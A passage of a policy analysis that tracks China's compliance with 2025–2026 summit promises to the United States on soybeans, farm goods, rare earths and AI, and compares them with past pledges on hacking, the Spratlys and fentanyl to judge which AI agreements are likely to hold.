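| Soybeans | 25 million tonnes a year through 2028 | On track for 2026 |
| Other farm goods | At least $17 billion a year through 2028 | A fraction of the promised amount |
| Rare earths | To "address U.S. concerns" about shortages | Shipments far below their level before the 2025 trade war |
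| Detained Americans | No public promise, though Washington wants two people released | Neither is free |
| AI | A dialogue, an exchange of views in November and an incident channel | Dialogue announced, but no public sign of a November session or a working channel |

The soybean result is less impressive than it looks, because China is mostly restoring purchases that it cut during the trade war. Jim Sutter, who heads the US Soybean Export Council, said that 25 million tonnes would bring sales back in line with the 24.2 million of 2024/25 (Yin, 2026, *US soybean export council highlights China market's key role*). China also had a commercial reason to buy, because stocks in Brazil, the top exporter, were running low (China Economic Review, 2026, *China buys 1MN tons of soy ahead of US summit*).

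*U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* (Good, 2026) reports that in early November, China's purchases of other American farm goods were heading for a seven-year low, with no reported sales of wheat or corn in the current marketing year. Beijing says that further purchases depend on tariff cuts the two governments agreed in September, which have not yet taken effect. That is a fair complaint about wheat and corn, but tariffs are not the whole explanation, because China has bought millions of tonnes of American soybeans, which still face a 13% Chinese duty.

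Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters in an article carried by AsiaOne that the Chinese had learned to fulfil a promise "step by step" rather than all at once. Holding something back gives Beijing a way to respond if Washington becomes tougher. This approach suits rare earths especially well, because China loses leverage whenever it lets American companies build up stocks.

### Who has gained more?

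Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group argues that China has gained "additional strategic space", both on Taiwan and through looser technology restrictions, while the United States has gained nothing strategically. Trivium China's Even Rogers Pay, by contrast, told Reuters that the easy agreements were already done and that a holding pattern was "actually a significant step" so soon after the midterm elections and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. Harding had similarly called the May summit a "successful maintenance check" on the relationship.

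Wang's view seems right about the direction but overstated. Trump has treated arms for Taiwan as negotiable, which is a gain for Beijing, but he has not adopted the wording on independence that Xi wanted, and the November chip rule tightened technology restrictions. Washington has also obtained controls on drug ingredients and an agreement to report AI incidents.

Much of what each side received, however, was relief from measures the other had imposed in 2025. American farmers regained a market, and Chinese exporters escaped some tariffs. Whether further delay helps Washington depends on which country can more quickly replace what it needs from the other. A quiet year helps somewhat to reduce miscalculation, whichever country is ahead.

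### What the kept promises have in common

Four features might explain why China kept some promises and not others.

| Promise | Could outsiders see compliance? | Did it suit China anyway? | Penalty for breaking it | Body to follow up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Partly | Partly | Possible sanctions | Dialogue, until 2017 | Restraint at first, then new attacks |
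| Spratly Islands, 2015 | Mostly | No | None stated | None | Broken in substance |
| Fentanyl, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Possible tariffs | Existing police talks | Kept |
| Fentanyl ingredients, 2023 and 2025 | Rules yes, enforcement partly | Mostly | Tariffs, until February 2026 | Working groups | Rules issued, enforcement uneven |
| Trade purchases, 2020 | Yes | No | Tariffs, which Biden did not impose | Regular reviews | Missed |
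| Soybeans, 2025 | Yes | Yes | End of the truce | Trade talks | On track |
| Other farm goods, 2026 | Yes | No | End of the truce | Board of Trade | Far behind |
| Rare earths, 2026 | Mostly | No | End of the truce | Trade talks | Far behind |

Self-interest fits the outcomes best. China already had some of the world's strictest drug laws and needed soybeans, while the Spratly bases and the rare earth licences gave it power it did not want to lose. Visibility seems to have mattered less, since seeing a breach helps only if someone is prepared to respond. Anyone with satellite images could see the runways and shelters being built, and monthly customs data showed the missed purchases.

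Threatening penalties seems to have worked better than imposing them. The threat of sanctions helped to secure the hacking pledge within weeks, but withdrawing the naval invitation did not get any missiles removed. As the 2020 reviews showed, follow-up bodies could not make China keep a promise it had little wish to keep, but they did help police act on a general promise about drugs and make arrests.

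Eight cases cannot prove much of this. Even if coin tosses decided the four features for every case, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one feature matched the outcomes in seven or more cases. Hindsight adds to the problem, because it is easy to decide that a promise suited China after learning that China kept it. The cases are also not independent, since three belong to the same trade bargaining. All eight are Chinese promises, although Beijing accuses Washington of breaking its word too, most recently over the November chip rule.

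### Applying the comparison to AI

With those limits in mind, the record suggests that the dialogue is the AI agreement most likely to be kept, because meetings require little of either government and each can see whether the other attends. If the dialogue follows the pattern of the fentanyl controls, most of its results will appear just before summits.

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons will probably hold as well because it suits both presidents, although compliance is hard to check and no body is responsible for following it up.

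The understanding on other military decisions, as Bessent described it, looks much more like Xi's statement on the Spratlys. Nobody has defined a "major" military action, just as nobody defined militarisation, and both armed forces will want more autonomy in their weapons as the technology improves. Each government could build what it likes and say it had kept its word, and this time satellites could not show otherwise.

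The incident channel most resembles the hacking pledge. Both governments have an interest in reporting commercial accidents but not those involving their own intelligence services, and the published texts set no penalty for failing to report. The hacking dialogue also faded within a year of a change of president. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so officials have about two years to make the channel routine enough that his successor would keep it.
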